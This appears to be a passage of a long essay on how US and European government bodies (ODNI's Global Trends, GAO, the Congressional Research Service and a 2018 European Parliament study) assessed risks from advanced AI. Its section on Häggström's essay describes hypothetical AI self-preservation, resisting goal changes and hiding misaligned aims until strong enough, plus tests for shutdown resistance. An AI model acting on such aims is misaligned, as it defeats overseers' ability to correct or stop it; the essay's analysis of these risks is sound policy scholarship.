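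The foreign partners included the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, the UK defence ministry's think tank. It writes a similar series, Global Strategic Trends, for British defence planners. The 2014 edition looked ahead to 2045 and the 2018 edition to 2050.

### AI in three editions

*Global Trends 2030* (ODNI, 2012) came out in December 2012, the year the Toronto team won ImageNet. Its headline projection was that the United States would most likely remain "first among equals". The technology chapter covered robots, self-driving vehicles and automated factories, mostly for their effects on work and industry. The report's list of eight "black swans", events that could badly upset its projections, included a severe pandemic and a solar storm but not AI.

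The next edition, which looked ahead to 2035, came out in January 2017, the same month as JASON's study. Its main findings now included AI, as a danger to jobs. The council warned that automation and AI could change industries faster than economies could adjust, which would put people out of work and close off the usual route by which poor countries develop.

Global Trends 2040 has a section on AI on pages 58 and 59. The National Intelligence Council expected AI applications to benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040, from health care to crop yields. It also expected them to disrupt labour markets, help authoritarian governments watch their citizens, and raise the risk that armies would start or escalate a fight by accident. A chart on page 58, covering 1970 to 2060, gives examples of narrow AI, such as spam filters and facial recognition, and then says of AGI that its "emergence and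 capability are unclear".

That was reasonable to write in March 2021, and more open-minded than JASON had been, but the council did not pursue the idea. The rest of the two pages is about narrow systems, and nothing in them mentions concern about losing control of AI.

### "Runaway AI" on page 65

The worry comes up six pages later, in the last paragraph of the technology chapter, under the heading "Existential Risks". The council wrote that advances in technology might increase the number of threats "that could damage life on a global scale". Then it gave examples: "Anthropomorphic risks include runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war." (The writers presumably meant "anthropogenic", caused by people. "Anthropomorphic" means having a human shape.)

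The council's definition is looser than researchers' definitions, because damage to life on a global scale need not threaten human survival or even civilisation. The council did not explain what "runaway AI" meant, how it might arise or what it would do. It described such dangers as "low-probability, high-impact events" that are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, and added that identifying them and planning ahead could provide some resilience.

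This counts as a mention, the second of the six steps. The phrase "low-probability" is too vague for the fifth, because it covers both nuclear war and runaway AI and the council gave no time period or evidence for either. A planner could at least look up decades of crises and near misses for nuclear war. But the council had just said that the emergence of AGI was unclear, which is a reason to leave the probability of runaway AI open rather than call it low.

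The council also described preparation as a way to withstand "exogenous shocks", or shocks from outside. A solar storm fits that description, but a runaway AI would come out of the competition described in the same chapter. On page 57 the council expected that latecomers might have to choose technologies before anyone fully understood the implications, and on page 58 it said that leaders were investing heavily in AI in the hope of being among the first to use it. On page 59 it noted that AI's opaque decision-making makes unexpected outcomes more likely. A race to deploy systems that nobody fully understands is a large part of the usual argument for worrying about AI. The council included the parts of that argument within nine pages of each other but did not connect them.

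### AI in the five scenarios

The council had a second chance to develop the idea in its scenarios, which are short histories of the years to 2040, written as if those years had already passed.

| Scenario | What drives events | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance of Democracies | Research cooperation among democracies after COVID-19 leads to an economic boom | One of several technologies behind the boom |
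| A World Adrift | Debt, ageing populations, climate events and political deadlock weaken the West while China gains influence | Not named; technology in general "fails to provide solutions" |
| Competitive Coexistence | The United States and China restore trade but remain rivals | Not named, though the two countries compete for technological dominance |
| Separate Silos | Trade disputes and security fears split the world into closed blocs | Helps some blocs manage with less trade |
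| Tragedy and Mobilization | A global famine leads to a worldwide movement for reform | Not named |

AI comes closest to driving events in the scenario Renaissance of Democracies, where coordinated research on AI, biotechnology and other fields produces a series of advances over ten years. The resulting growth helps democratic governments provide better services and win back public trust. By the mid-2030s the United States and its allies lead the world in AI, robotics, energy storage and three other technologies. The story would work just as well with breakthroughs in biotechnology alone. The democracies agree to limit one harm, disinformation.

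None of the five scenarios includes a machine reaching human-level intelligence or escaping human control. They differ in trade, alliances, climate and the strength of democracy, but not in whether AGI arrives, even though the report's own chart marked that as an open question.

The National Intelligence Council's scenario Tragedy and Mobilization describes a catastrophe in detail, with dates, places and deaths. Warming and acidic oceans devastate fisheries in the early 2030s, harvests fall in the main grain regions, and hoarding turns the shortage into famine. Thousands of people die in three days of violence in Philadelphia after rumours about bread spread on social media. Governments fall, Green parties win elections across Europe, and a new Human Security Council expels members that break their promises. The National Intelligence Council calls this famine an "existential threat". It had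 chosen a danger that climate scientists and agronomists could help it describe.

The report's five scenarios could not cover everything. The council meant them to widen readers' sense of what was possible, and it gave no scenario to nuclear war or an engineered pandemic either. This is a fair defence of leaving out runaway AI, but a weaker defence of leaving out very capable AI altogether, because the council expected AI to affect almost every part of life by 2040, and a large difference in its capabilities would change all five scenarios.

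Having a scenario would not have guaranteed that anyone was ready for it. The National Intelligence Council recalled in *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* that earlier editions had included a pandemic scenario, but admitted that it had "lacked a full picture" of how disruptive a pandemic could be.

### The end of the series

The 2040 edition was the last, because ODNI rejected the draft of its successor and abolished the Strategic Futures Group in August 2025. The closure was part of a reorganisation that ODNI (2025) said would shrink the office by more than 40 percent. According to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025), Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, also abolished the External Research Council, which she likewise accused of partisanship.

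The National Intelligence Council itself survived and took over work from several other offices that Gabbard was cutting back. Money does not seem to have been the main reason for closing the group. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* lists estimated savings for four other parts of the reorganisation, from $7 million to $40 million a year, but none for the Strategic Futures Group. Outsiders cannot easily judge the claim of partisanship without the draft. Maria Langan-Riekhof, the group's director when it wrote the 2040 edition, took that post in 2019, during Trump's first term, according to TVC News' *U.S. DNI Tulsi Gabbard dismisses top intel officials to curb weaponisation*.

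Paul Pillar, a former intelligence officer, criticised the decision in a column on QOSHE, *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He credited earlier editions with foreseeing the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. The group published its last edition twenty months before ChatGPT came out, so it never updated its one sentence on runaway AI.

Gabbard also gave new instructions to IARPA, the intelligence research agency that Matheny had directed in 2016. ODNI said IARPA was to invest in solutions to near-term problems rather than "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant" to the agencies' needs.

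## Assessments for the US Congress by GAO and the Congressional Research Service

GAO and the Congressional Research Service do research for Congress and do not answer to the president. In 2018, each published an introduction to AI for members of Congress. Both described human-level AI as decades away. Later that year, GAO asked the national security agencies an open-ended question about long-term threats, and general AI was among the examples it published.

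GAO's technology assessors can offer policy options but may not endorse one. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, works only for Congress and has a similar rule. Its analysts can explain a bill, report the arguments on each side and list what Congress could do, but they do not recommend a choice. In their work on AI, they often suggest what Congress "may consider". Analysts at both agencies can still describe a danger under these rules.

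### How GAO set up its assessment

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came out of a two-day meeting of experts in Washington in July 2017. Gene Dodaro, the head of GAO, decided to hold the meeting after consulting his staff about possible topics. GAO then briefed Republican and Democratic staff of the House science committee, who wrote a letter requesting the work.

Before the meeting, GAO consulted the committee's staff and chose four sectors to study in detail: cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. It considered all four high-consequence and wanted a range of uses, benefits and risks. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, helped GAO find participants, chosen partly for their knowledge of these sectors. Twenty-one experts took part, and most of the scheduled talks lasted seven or eight minutes.

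Jack Clark, then OpenAI's director of strategy and later a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two of the talks, the second called "AI in the greater interest of humanity". GAO did not attribute remarks to individuals, so readers cannot tell whether he raised any long-term danger. GAO also consulted Andrew Ng, a prominent sceptic of such worries.

Five participants declared investments or positions that their advice might affect. GAO decided that these conflicts did not matter, partly because the group was balanced and partly because the report would make no recommendations.

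### Three waves and general AI

GAO took its account of progress in AI from John Launchbury, who in 2016 had described three waves of AI for DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

- First-wave systems follow rules that experts have written, as tax software does. They reason well within those rules but can't learn.
- Second-wave systems learn patterns from data. They include voice assistants and self-driving cars, and GAO credited them with only minimal ability to reason.
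- Third-wave systems would combine both strengths, adapt to new situations and explain their decisions. GAO's example was a ship that could spend months at sea without a crew's help, avoiding other vessels and carrying out its tasks.

Launchbury thought the third wave had only just begun. His scheme helps show why a face-recognition system cannot explain its matches, but it is a poor guide to how AI might become more general. It implies that abstract reasoning requires a new kind of system. Two years later, GPT-3 showed a wide range of abilities even though it was just a much larger second-wave system.

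GAO defined general AI separately, as a system with intelligence comparable to a person's, "or beyond", across the situations people deal with. Its fictional examples were Lieutenant Commander Data from *Star Trek* and HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL kills most of a spaceship's crew after learning that the astronauts plan to disconnect it. GAO used HAL only to illustrate the definition, and mentioned no danger in either of its two passages on general AI.

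GAO reported that some observers thought general AI was unlikely for decades, and then discussed what policymakers should consider "in the interim". White House officials had also put general AI decades away in 2016, but unlike GAO, they described what people feared about it.

### What the four sectors let in

In each of the four sectors, companies or public agencies were already using or testing AI, and laws and regulators were already in place, so the risks discussed were specific. Participants worried about biased scores in sentencing and parole, hackers corrupting the data a system learns from, and altered images that could make a car mistake a yield sign for a stop sign. These are real problems, but the danger from a system more capable than people at almost everything does not belong to any one sector.

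Participants still raised parts of the alignment problem. One imagined someone programming an AI to learn to make money, which it then did in a "nefarious way". The AI's goal was badly specified, as with the cleaning robot that hides the mess. But the participant was discussing financial regulation, where the law on market manipulation depends on intent, so the question was how anyone could prosecute the system's creator. Another participant asked whether AI would eventually be competent enough to manipulate people, especially those with dementia. A third wanted research on "computational ethics", because designers could not anticipate everything that might go wrong.

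GAO also mentioned the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up in 2017. The principles include planning against catastrophic and existential risks, but GAO listed the principles only as one of several sets of ethical considerations.

### The policy questions

The participants wanted policymakers to consider four issues:

1. How to get companies to share data. One suggestion was a protected "safe space" like the one in aviation, which researchers credited with reducing accidents.
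2. How to divide the costs of security between manufacturers and users. One participant suggested rating computer systems for resistance to hackers, as the government rates cars for crash safety.
3. How to update regulation, for example by letting financial regulators collect data continuously and analyse it with AI.
4. How much risk to accept, and what to compare an AI system with.

On the last question, one participant argued that the baseline should be current human practice, because demanding perfection would block useful systems. That baseline is sensible for cars, since safety officials can compare the crash rates of human drivers and automated cars. It would be much less useful for a system that does something no person can. A good average record is also weak evidence about the chance of a rare disaster.

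Another participant thought that regulators of automated vehicles would not get ahead of the industry, and that the government should not set standards prematurely. It could instead issue guidance first and turn the best practices into standards as they developed. This approach relies on early failures being small enough to learn from, which is usually true of car crashes but would not be true of the catastrophe Bostrom described.

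Tim Persons, GAO's chief scientist, said in the podcast *Technology Assessment* (2018) that it was appropriate to be "concerned but not overly concerned". GAO's next projects dealt mainly with existing uses of AI. In June 2018 it told Congress, in testimony also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that it was studying automation's effect on labour markets and planning a forum on AI in health care. In 2021 it published an accountability framework, organised around governance, data, performance and monitoring, to help auditors and agencies check AI systems.

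### Asking the security agencies

In 2017 a House committee told GAO to identify emerging threats of high consequence for national security. For *Long-Range Emerging Threats Facing the United States As Identified by Federal Agencies* (December 2018), GAO sent a questionnaire to 45 organisations in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and in ODNI, asking each to describe threats that might arise in about five years or more, or at an unknown time.

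Eight organisations replied that they did not identify threats of this kind, and another office answered for a ninth. Twenty-eight of the remaining 36 completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 78 percent. Two responded more than three months late, so GAO used the answers from the other 26, which had named about 210 threats. Its analysts sorted these into 26 broader threats in four categories.

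| Category | Threats | Where AI appears in the public descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Adversaries' political and military advancements | 8 | A tool for information campaigns against the United States and its allies |
| Dual-use technologies | 6 | A threat in its own right |
| Weapons | 9 | Used for surveillance and for finding US submarines |
| Events and demographic changes | 3 | Not mentioned |

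In its one-sentence entry on AI, GAO wrote that cheap commercial designs could give adversaries "increased access to AI", and that adversaries could "apply AI to areas such as weapons and technology". GAO listed two examples beside the entry, "Nation-State and Non-State Development of AI" and "Intelligent Systems with General AI".

The second example suggests that at least one security organisation considered general AI a possible threat in 2018, since it raised the subject in answer to an open question from GAO. The public version does not explain why, or what such a system might do, so its entry reaches at most the second of the six steps, where a document only names a danger. GAO had issued a classified version in September with a profile of each threat, including its effects and questions for Congress to ask, and then removed the sensitive material for the public version.

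GAO defined a threat as an actor with the capability and intent to do harm, or an event that could do harm. A laboratory losing control of its own AI would count as an event. But GAO classed AI with dual-use technologies, which it described as risky "in an adversary's hands", and reserved the events category for disease, climate change and migration. GAO also noted that many respondents had focused on threats from outside the United States. This scheme treats general AI as dangerous if China builds it, but has no obvious place for an American system that nobody can control.

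In March, GAO had used DARPA's account of the three waves of AI, but DARPA was one of two organisations that replied to the questionnaire too late to be counted. ODNI returned an incomplete questionnaire that listed no threats and referred GAO to the 2017 edition of Global Trends, which described AI mainly as a danger to jobs.

The survey did not rank the threats or examine responses to them. Defense and intelligence officials told GAO that their organisations gave more attention and resources to threats less than five years away. General AI would have had to compete for the remaining attention and resources with hypersonic missiles and pandemics, which had far clearer scenarios.

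### The Congressional Research Service on military AI

In April 2018, the Congressional Research Service published *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a guide to the Pentagon's use of AI. The service classified all existing systems as narrow AI and wrote that experts generally agreed that general AI was "many decades" away.

The service's claim was stronger than GAO's, which attributed a similar view only to "some observers". It also fits poorly with Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which half the respondents thought there was at least a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, only 22 years after the service wrote. The two definitions of human-level AI differed, but the survey was evidence that experts disagreed. A member of Congress who read the service's sentence would have seen no reason to ask about general AI.

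The service discussed human control mainly in relation to weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. It cited a letter to the UN from Elon Musk and 114 other technology leaders, who warned that such weapons could allow war "at a scale greater than ever". It also quoted General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking US military officer, who told senators that it was not reasonable to "put robots in charge" of whether to take a human life. Pentagon policy required commanders to be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Selva and the letter's signatories were concerned with how much authority people should give a machine, rather than with Bostrom's problem of a machine that people could not stop.

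The Congressional Research Service suggested that the most immediate policy concern among AI analysts might be the lack of an independent body, in the Pentagon or elsewhere in government, to develop and enforce AI safety standards. It also reported that unpredictable failures would be worse in the complex settings where the military operates. An independent body with real authority would help whether the system was a drone that misread a target or a far more capable one with the wrong goal. The service could report the lack of such a body to Congress but could not recommend creating one.

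Much of the rest of the report was about competition. The service opened with China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever led the field would "rule the world". It then described barriers that slowed the Pentagon, such as a purchasing process that took an average of 91 months from defining a requirement to a first working capability. Commercial software companies typically delivered a product in six to nine months.

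The Congressional Research Service updated the report in January 2019. In the first lines of the summary, its analysts added "other nations" alongside the Pentagon as developers of military AI, and added information operations to the list of uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* came out in November 2020, the year OpenAI described GPT-3. It opens almost exactly as the 2019 update does, describing AI as a "rapidly growing field of technology".

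### The case for restraint and the case against

Both bodies had good reasons to be cautious. They serve members of both parties, who have to trust them on subjects from tax to nuclear waste, and Congress had stopped funding one technology assessment agency in 1995. In 2018, members of Congress were deciding how much to spend on military AI and whether to write rules for self-driving cars. Neither decision depended on when general AI would arrive. There was little evidence beyond expert opinion about the risk of human extinction from AI, and an assessor who gave it a few pages might have seemed to take a side in a dispute among researchers.

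The two bodies can fairly say that they answered the questions Congress asked, but this defence is stronger for the threat survey, which a House committee had ordered, than for GAO's technology assessment. For the assessment, Dodaro had already decided to hold the forum when the committee's staff wrote their letter, and GAO helped to choose the sectors. GAO also chose a broad question about the "future promise" and principal risks of AI, which could have included general AI.

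GAO included speculative claims about AI's benefits. It reported a consulting firm's estimate that AI could double the annual growth rates of 12 developed economies by 2035, and participants' view that some benefits might be "hard to imagine". A neutral assessor that reports such claims can also report forecasts of severe harm, as long as it attributes both and explains how weak the evidence is.

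GAO left the dispute among researchers out of its passages on general AI, but it could have summarised both positions next to its definition without taking a side. The White House report had explained the fear, and why officials doubted it, in only about half a page. The White House had also collected public comments on both sides in 2016, including those of MIRI and AAAI. Michael Garris, who by 2017 co-chaired the subcommittee that had written the White House report, attended GAO's forum.

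## The European Parliament's 2018 study on whether to fear AI

In March 2018, the European Parliamentary Research Service published *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, a collection of four essays by outside experts. It covered both sides of the dispute over whether AI threatens humanity, which GAO's AI assessment, published the same month, had left out. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, dismissed the threat as a fantasy. Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Sweden, thought a catastrophe plausible enough to prepare for. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher at Oxford, described what people could gain from AI if they avoided its dangers. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz, proposed a global charter and gave the EU fifteen recommendations.

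### A workshop on optimism

The essays came from the Science and Technology Options Assessment (STOA), a panel of members of the European Parliament that works with a Scientific Foresight Unit in the Parliament's research service. In February 2017 the Parliament approved recommendations on civil law for robots, which introduced many members to the idea of "electronic personality", a legal status for machines. María Teresa Giménez Barbat, a Spanish liberal on the panel, then asked STOA for an event on whether people could be optimistic about AI.

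STOA held the workshop in Brussels on 19 October 2017. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker opened it with a lecture on rational optimism. *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017) reports that he used long-run measures of human wellbeing to argue that life was getting better and that people had every reason to expect this to continue. The four panellists then discussed whether the same optimism was rational for AI. Pinker's data could not settle that question, because past gains in lifespan and declines in war are weak evidence about a technology that nobody has built yet.

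The panellists turned their talks into essays, and STOA let them argue "on their own terms and in their own style" (Boucher, 2018, *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence*). Pinker endorsed the collection, although Häggström criticises him at length in it. The Parliament also issued a Spanish edition, *¿Debemos temer a la inteligencia artificial?* (Bentley, Brundage and colleagues, 2018), with STOA's usual disclaimer that the authors alone are responsible for the content and that their opinions do not necessarily reflect the Parliament's position. A study of AI ethics published by the European Parliament (2020) has a very similar notice, so the disclaimer is not evidence of embarrassment about these essays.

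As an outside contributor, Häggström could write about human extinction without first persuading a committee. The White House report of 2016 needed the agreement of the Committee on Technology, and its half page on the subject is cautious as a result. But nobody at the Parliament had to decide whether Bentley or Häggström was right, or to answer Metzinger's recommendations. The danger had reached the third of the six steps, where people argue about it, but only outside contributors were arguing.

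Giménez Barbat, the only politician to write in the collection, contributed the foreword. She warned legislators against writing laws for problems that do not exist. She gave the idea that a superintelligence would inevitably turn against humanity as an example of an exaggerated fear and cited Bentley in support, though none of the four authors had claimed this was inevitable.

### Bentley's three laws

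Bentley complained that the public heard about AI from philosophers and entrepreneurs more often than from the people who build it. He summarised what he thought those people had learned in three "laws":

1. Intelligence grows only in response to challenges. A police camera system that reads number plates would not become any cleverer if its makers let it modify itself, because reading number plates does not require it to. To develop general abilities, an AI would need a long series of harder and more varied problems and a reward for solving them.
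2. Intelligence needs the right structure. A trillion simulated neurons would not outthink a brain with a hundred billion unless someone had organised them properly, and each kind of problem calls for a different organisation. Bentley wrote that no AI in existence could use one method to process speech, drive a car, learn a complex video game, steer a robot down a busy street, wash dishes and plan a company's investments.
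3. Intelligence needs exhaustive testing. A system that sorts objects by one feature with ten possible values, such as colour, has ten kinds of object to get right. With two such features it has a hundred, and with a hundred features the number is a one followed by a hundred zeros. Any change to the design could break something that worked before, so the tests have to start again.

If all three are true, AI can improve only as fast as people set it new problems, invent new structures and check the results. Computers may double in speed every eighteen months, but the testing required also grows exponentially, which cancels the gain. Bentley concluded that no AI would run out of control. He added that even if someone built a superintelligence, there was no evidence that it would want to hurt anyone. He argued that people would shape AI to suit them, as they had done by breeding dogs and cats.

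Bentley also distrusted forecasts. In 1961 Claude Shannon, one of the founders of computer science, expected laboratories to produce something close to the robots of science fiction within ten or fifteen years. Bentley thought such claims led to a cycle of publicity, heavy investment and new regulation, followed by disappointment and a collapse in funding. He wanted regulators to work on the AI already in use. He asked where the road tests for self-driving cars were, and where the signals were to show pedestrians that a car had detected them.

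Those requests are sensible, but the mathematics behind the laws proves less than Bentley needed. His second law relies on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no algorithm beats all others on all problems. The theorem averages over every possible problem, including those with no pattern. The problems people care about have much in common, so one method could be good at most of them without contradicting the theorem.

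The third law is about whether anyone should trust a system, not what it can do. A laboratory could build a very capable system long before it had finished testing it. Bentley quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who could not see why anyone would install such machines on a large scale without many tests. But a company might do so if it feared losing to a competitor. In the next essay, Brundage listed races that push developers to neglect safety among the dangers people would have to avoid.

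### Häggström's case for taking catastrophe seriously

Häggström recalls in *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink of the great AI breakthrough* (Häggström, 2024) that he at first thought "rational optimism" was a contradiction in terms and regarded "both optimism and pessimism as biased distortions of the evidence at hand". The one attitude he was willing to call rational was to form a well-calibrated view of the future and then act as if the chances of a good future depended on what people do.

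His essay covers unemployment and autonomous weapons before superintelligence. He divides the question of whether superintelligence is a real danger into whether anyone will build one and what it would be inclined to do.

Häggström argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had made the human brain the most intelligent arrangement of matter possible, so better arrangements probably exist. If a computer can simulate one of them, then a superintelligent program is possible, though he did not know how hard it would be to find. In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, the median estimate for human-level AI was 2050, and respondents gave superintelligence about even odds of following within thirty years, but individual answers varied enormously. Häggström concluded that superintelligence could arrive within decades, within centuries or never, and he warned readers not to assume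 it is far off just because its date is uncertain.

He later doubted that an AI would need every human ability to be dangerous. In *Artificial general intelligence and the common sense argument* (Häggström, 2021), he described a program that was better than any person at solving Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes around a maze. The program apparently never learned that a box pushed into a corner stays there, which every human player notices quickly. He saw no clear reason why an AI with similar gaps in its common sense could not do something much bigger.

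For what a superintelligence would do, Häggström relied on the argument that Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had developed. Its first claim, that a very capable system could have almost any goal, is known as the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence, on this view, is skill at steering the world towards a goal, and being very good at that does not make the goal wise. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Besides staying switched on and acquiring resources, Häggström listed three:

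- improving its own software and hardware;
- keeping its final goal unchanged;
- if its goal conflicts with human values, hiding that until it is strong enough to overcome resistance.

Keeping the goal unchanged is the least obvious of these. Suppose that an AI exists to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers switching to conserving ecosystems. It would judge the switch by the only standard it has, the number of paperclips. Conserving ecosystems would produce fewer, so it would keep its old goal. For the same reason, it would resist if its makers tried to change the goal.

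Häggström concluded from these claims that people must give an AI acceptable goals before it becomes superintelligent, because they are unlikely to get a chance afterwards. This requires a technical method for putting goals into a machine and a decision about whose goals they should be. He thought both problems were very hard and could take decades to solve, so he wanted the research to begin even if superintelligence was decades away.

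The paperclip story ends with the machine turning the planet, its inhabitants and eventually the visible universe into paperclips. Häggström called it a deliberate caricature and knew of nobody who feared that literal outcome. The story is a good way to explain the logic but would not help a risk planner, who would want to know which systems fail first, how quickly and who could still intervene.

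### His answers to Pinker

Pinker had agreed at the workshop that a machine told to survive might destroy people to do so, but his remedy was "don't build such stupid systems!" This dismayed Häggström, who had explained minutes earlier that a capable system would probably adopt survival as an aim even if nobody told it to. In 2019 Pinker repeated that nobody would ever build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips. He is surely right about that, but his answer works only if engineers can reliably write down everything else they care about, which is the problem alignment researchers were trying to solve.

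Pinker also thought that only a madman would build swarms of small robots that use facial recognition to attack people, and that modern engineering is done by large teams rather than lone geniuses. Häggström replied by pointing to the Manhattan Project, in which a very large team of sane people built the atomic bomb.

Pinker also worried that the public, already anxious about nuclear war and the climate, might give up on the future if experts added another threat. Häggström accepted that this worry might have some merit. But he argued that if the threat from AI is imaginary, people should stop discussing it for that reason alone, and if it is real, silence could get them killed. Since nobody knows whether it is real, he thought open discussion best fitted the Enlightenment values that Pinker defends. His argument is convincing for a parliament, whose members can hear evidence without frightening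 anyone, but a little less so for newspaper headlines.

### Where Bentley and Häggström disagree

Bentley and Häggström both regarded the AI of 2017 as narrow, and both admitted that engineers often could not explain why their best methods worked. They disagreed about who would improve AI. Bentley assumed that people would always have to set the challenges and design the structures. Häggström thought that an AI good enough at designing AI could take over that work, though he left open whether each improvement would make the next one easier or harder.

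At the workshop, Bentley had said that superintelligence would not emerge and that it was irrational even to imagine it. He cited the experience of AI developers, who had to invent a new algorithm for every new problem. Häggström answered that the human brain is already a general problem-solver, and that only dogma could make anyone certain that scientists would never find another. Bentley could fairly reply that the brain is a collection of specialised parts, which evolution tested on countless animals over billions of years. That suggests the search will be long, but it doesn't justify certainty that it will fail, and Häggström's argument required only a reasonable chance of success.

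Later events have tested parts of Bentley's argument. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, so its opponent improved whenever it did. This gave it the many challenges that Bentley's first law requires, without people having to invent each one. But people still had to supply the rules, and a board game has a clear winner, which most human problems lack.

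GPT-3 was stronger evidence against the law about structure. Häggström noted in 2021 that OpenAI had gone from GPT-2 to GPT-3 through greater scale alone, without new methods, and that nobody knew where the gains from scale would stop. One network could now handle many kinds of task. Bentley could still partly defend the law in 2021, since GPT-3 could not drive a car or wash dishes, and the text it had learned from was itself an enormous supply of varied problems. Both men's accounts also give researchers something to measure, namely how much AI speeds up AI research and whether the effect grows.

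Bentley's and Häggström's assumptions about AI's goals are harder to test. Bentley expected people to select for friendly machines, as breeders select for friendly dogs, and he treated a wish to dominate as a human trait that AI would have no reason to share. Häggström agreed that AI would not inherit human aggression, but he thought it could still be dangerous because people might get in the way of its goals, even if it had no feelings about them.

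Researchers can partly test for instrumental convergence in weaker systems by giving an AI a task, arranging for someone to switch it off before it finishes, and seeing whether it interferes. Resistance would be evidence for instrumental convergence at that level of ability. Good behaviour would be more ambiguous, because a harmless system and one hiding its aims would both cooperate. This is a problem for Bentley, since breeding and testing both select for what people can observe, and a machine that knew it was being tested could pass. It is also a problem for Häggström, because a theory that also explains good behaviour is hard to refute by watching behaviour. Researchers would have to examine how the system works inside, or observe it when it does not know anyone is watching.

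The practical advice in the study's essays conflicts less than their tone suggests. The EU could certify self-driving cars and also fund alignment research. Bentley feared that alarm about superintelligence would distract regulators and lead to deaths on the roads, but he offered no evidence that either kind of work had displaced the other.

### Brundage's conditional optimism

Brundage thought researchers had written a good deal about the dangers of advanced AI but little about exactly how it might benefit people in the long run. He wrote his essay to address those benefits, and warned readers not to take it as a forecast.

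Brundage's argument begins with what he called scalable competence. A skilled translator can help a few clients, whereas a translation program can serve millions of people at once. AI skills can be copied as easily as other software, and people can in principle apply them to almost any goal. He inferred three possible benefits from this.

AI would speed up tasks, including scientific research that might otherwise take generations or exceed what human memory can handle. People and governments would find it easier to cooperate, because AI could check whether everyone was keeping an agreement. Brundage gave the example of nuclear non-proliferation, where inspectors could use AI to combine many sources of data and fly cheap drones to places that are hard to monitor. If machines could do every job, people could live well without unwanted work and spend their time on art, games, children or friends.

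All of this depends on conditions that Brundage listed and assumed people had met. They would have to solve the control problem, so that AI systems pursue the intended goals and do not resist correction, prevent a dangerous concentration of power and wealth, and avoid reckless races between developers. Brundage thought the more extreme safety failures, such as a system that evades shutdown, were unlikely with the AI of the time, but called a solution essential for more powerful systems.

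The essay's argument therefore depends mostly on the "if". A legislator could learn from it what was at stake, but not how likely the good outcome was or what to do first. The essay is useful in the dispute between optimists and pessimists, though, because it shows that someone can expect enormous benefits and still accept almost everything Häggström said about the danger.

The section on cooperation is the most uncomfortable, because governments that use surveillance to verify a treaty could also use it to find dissidents. Brundage suggested technical safeguards, such as software that analyses encrypted data without anyone seeing the contents. He conceded that AI could also support a stable worldwide authoritarian state, which falls under researchers' broader definition of existential risk.

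### Metzinger's charter

*Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter* (Metzinger, 2018) is the only essay in the study addressed directly to the EU. Metzinger worried that if one country set strict safety rules, research would move to countries with lax ones, much as companies move profits to tax havens. He thought only rules that bound every country involved could prevent this. His fifteen recommendations cover six subjects.

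| Subject | What Metzinger wanted |
|---|---|
| A race to the bottom in safety standards | A European AI charter immediately, a political process towards a global one, and money for international cooperation |
| An AI arms race | A ban on research into offensive autonomous weapons in the EU, research on how much autonomy is acceptable in purely defensive ones, and a major diplomatic initiative |
| Artificial consciousness | A ban on research that aims at creating it or risks doing so, and funding to study machine consciousness and its ethics |
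| Social cohesion | A fair distribution of the gains from AI, and research on basic income, negative income tax and retraining |
| Research ethics | A concrete code of conduct for researchers, and training for a new generation of specialised ethicists |
| The slowness of government | New structures that let institutions respond and enforce rules much faster |

The most unusual proposal is Metzinger's ban on any research that "risks" creating consciousness. He feared that researchers might create systems that can suffer, perhaps by accident, and then copy them in vast numbers. They would have no legal status and nobody to represent them. But he also wrote that scientists disagree about what produces consciousness, so the ban could apply to almost no research or to most advanced AI, depending on which theory a regulator believed.

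In his essay, Metzinger asked when it would be rational to abandon a line of research altogether. One of his examples was the danger Häggström described, "an explosive evolution of autonomously self-optimising systems not reliably aligned with human values". He pointed to influenza researchers who had voluntarily paused experiments that could make viruses more dangerous, and thought that AI researchers could in principle do the same. He didn't say what should trigger such a pause, and none of the fifteen recommendations mentions loss of control.

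Metzinger was pessimistic about his own main proposal, calling successful cooperation on safety standards "a highly unlikely outcome" given the incentives. Häggström later argued that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a competitor has less reason to hold back if it expects nobody else to. As a first step, Metzinger suggested that rivals who distrust each other might find common ground by working out the worst outcomes together, since neither side would want them. That would have been a good task for a foresight unit, but he did not sketch such an outcome himself.

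### What STOA and the Parliament did next

In March 2019 Philip Boucher, the official who had run the project and written its introduction, returned to the subject in *Why artificial intelligence matters* (Boucher, 2019). The paper opens by contrasting tools for the early diagnosis of cancer with self-replicating robots that could have extreme implications for humanity "centuries from now". Boucher called the robots "a speculated and unlikely future" and the medical tools a fact. He wrote that all kinds of AI were worth discussing, as long as people were clear about which kind they meant.

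A project summary on the website of EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessors, describes a briefing with one part on today's AI and another on longer-term opportunities and challenges that depend on developments "that may never happen". The separation is useful because a member of parliament voting on medical software does not need a theory of superintelligence. Boucher's example of robots that reproduce is less fair. Häggström had written about software with the wrong goal, which does not require such robots, and had cited a survey whose median date for human-level AI was 2050. A reader who first met the subject through Boucher's robots would have placed it several centuries later, although Boucher had written the year before that nobody could predict how AI would develop.

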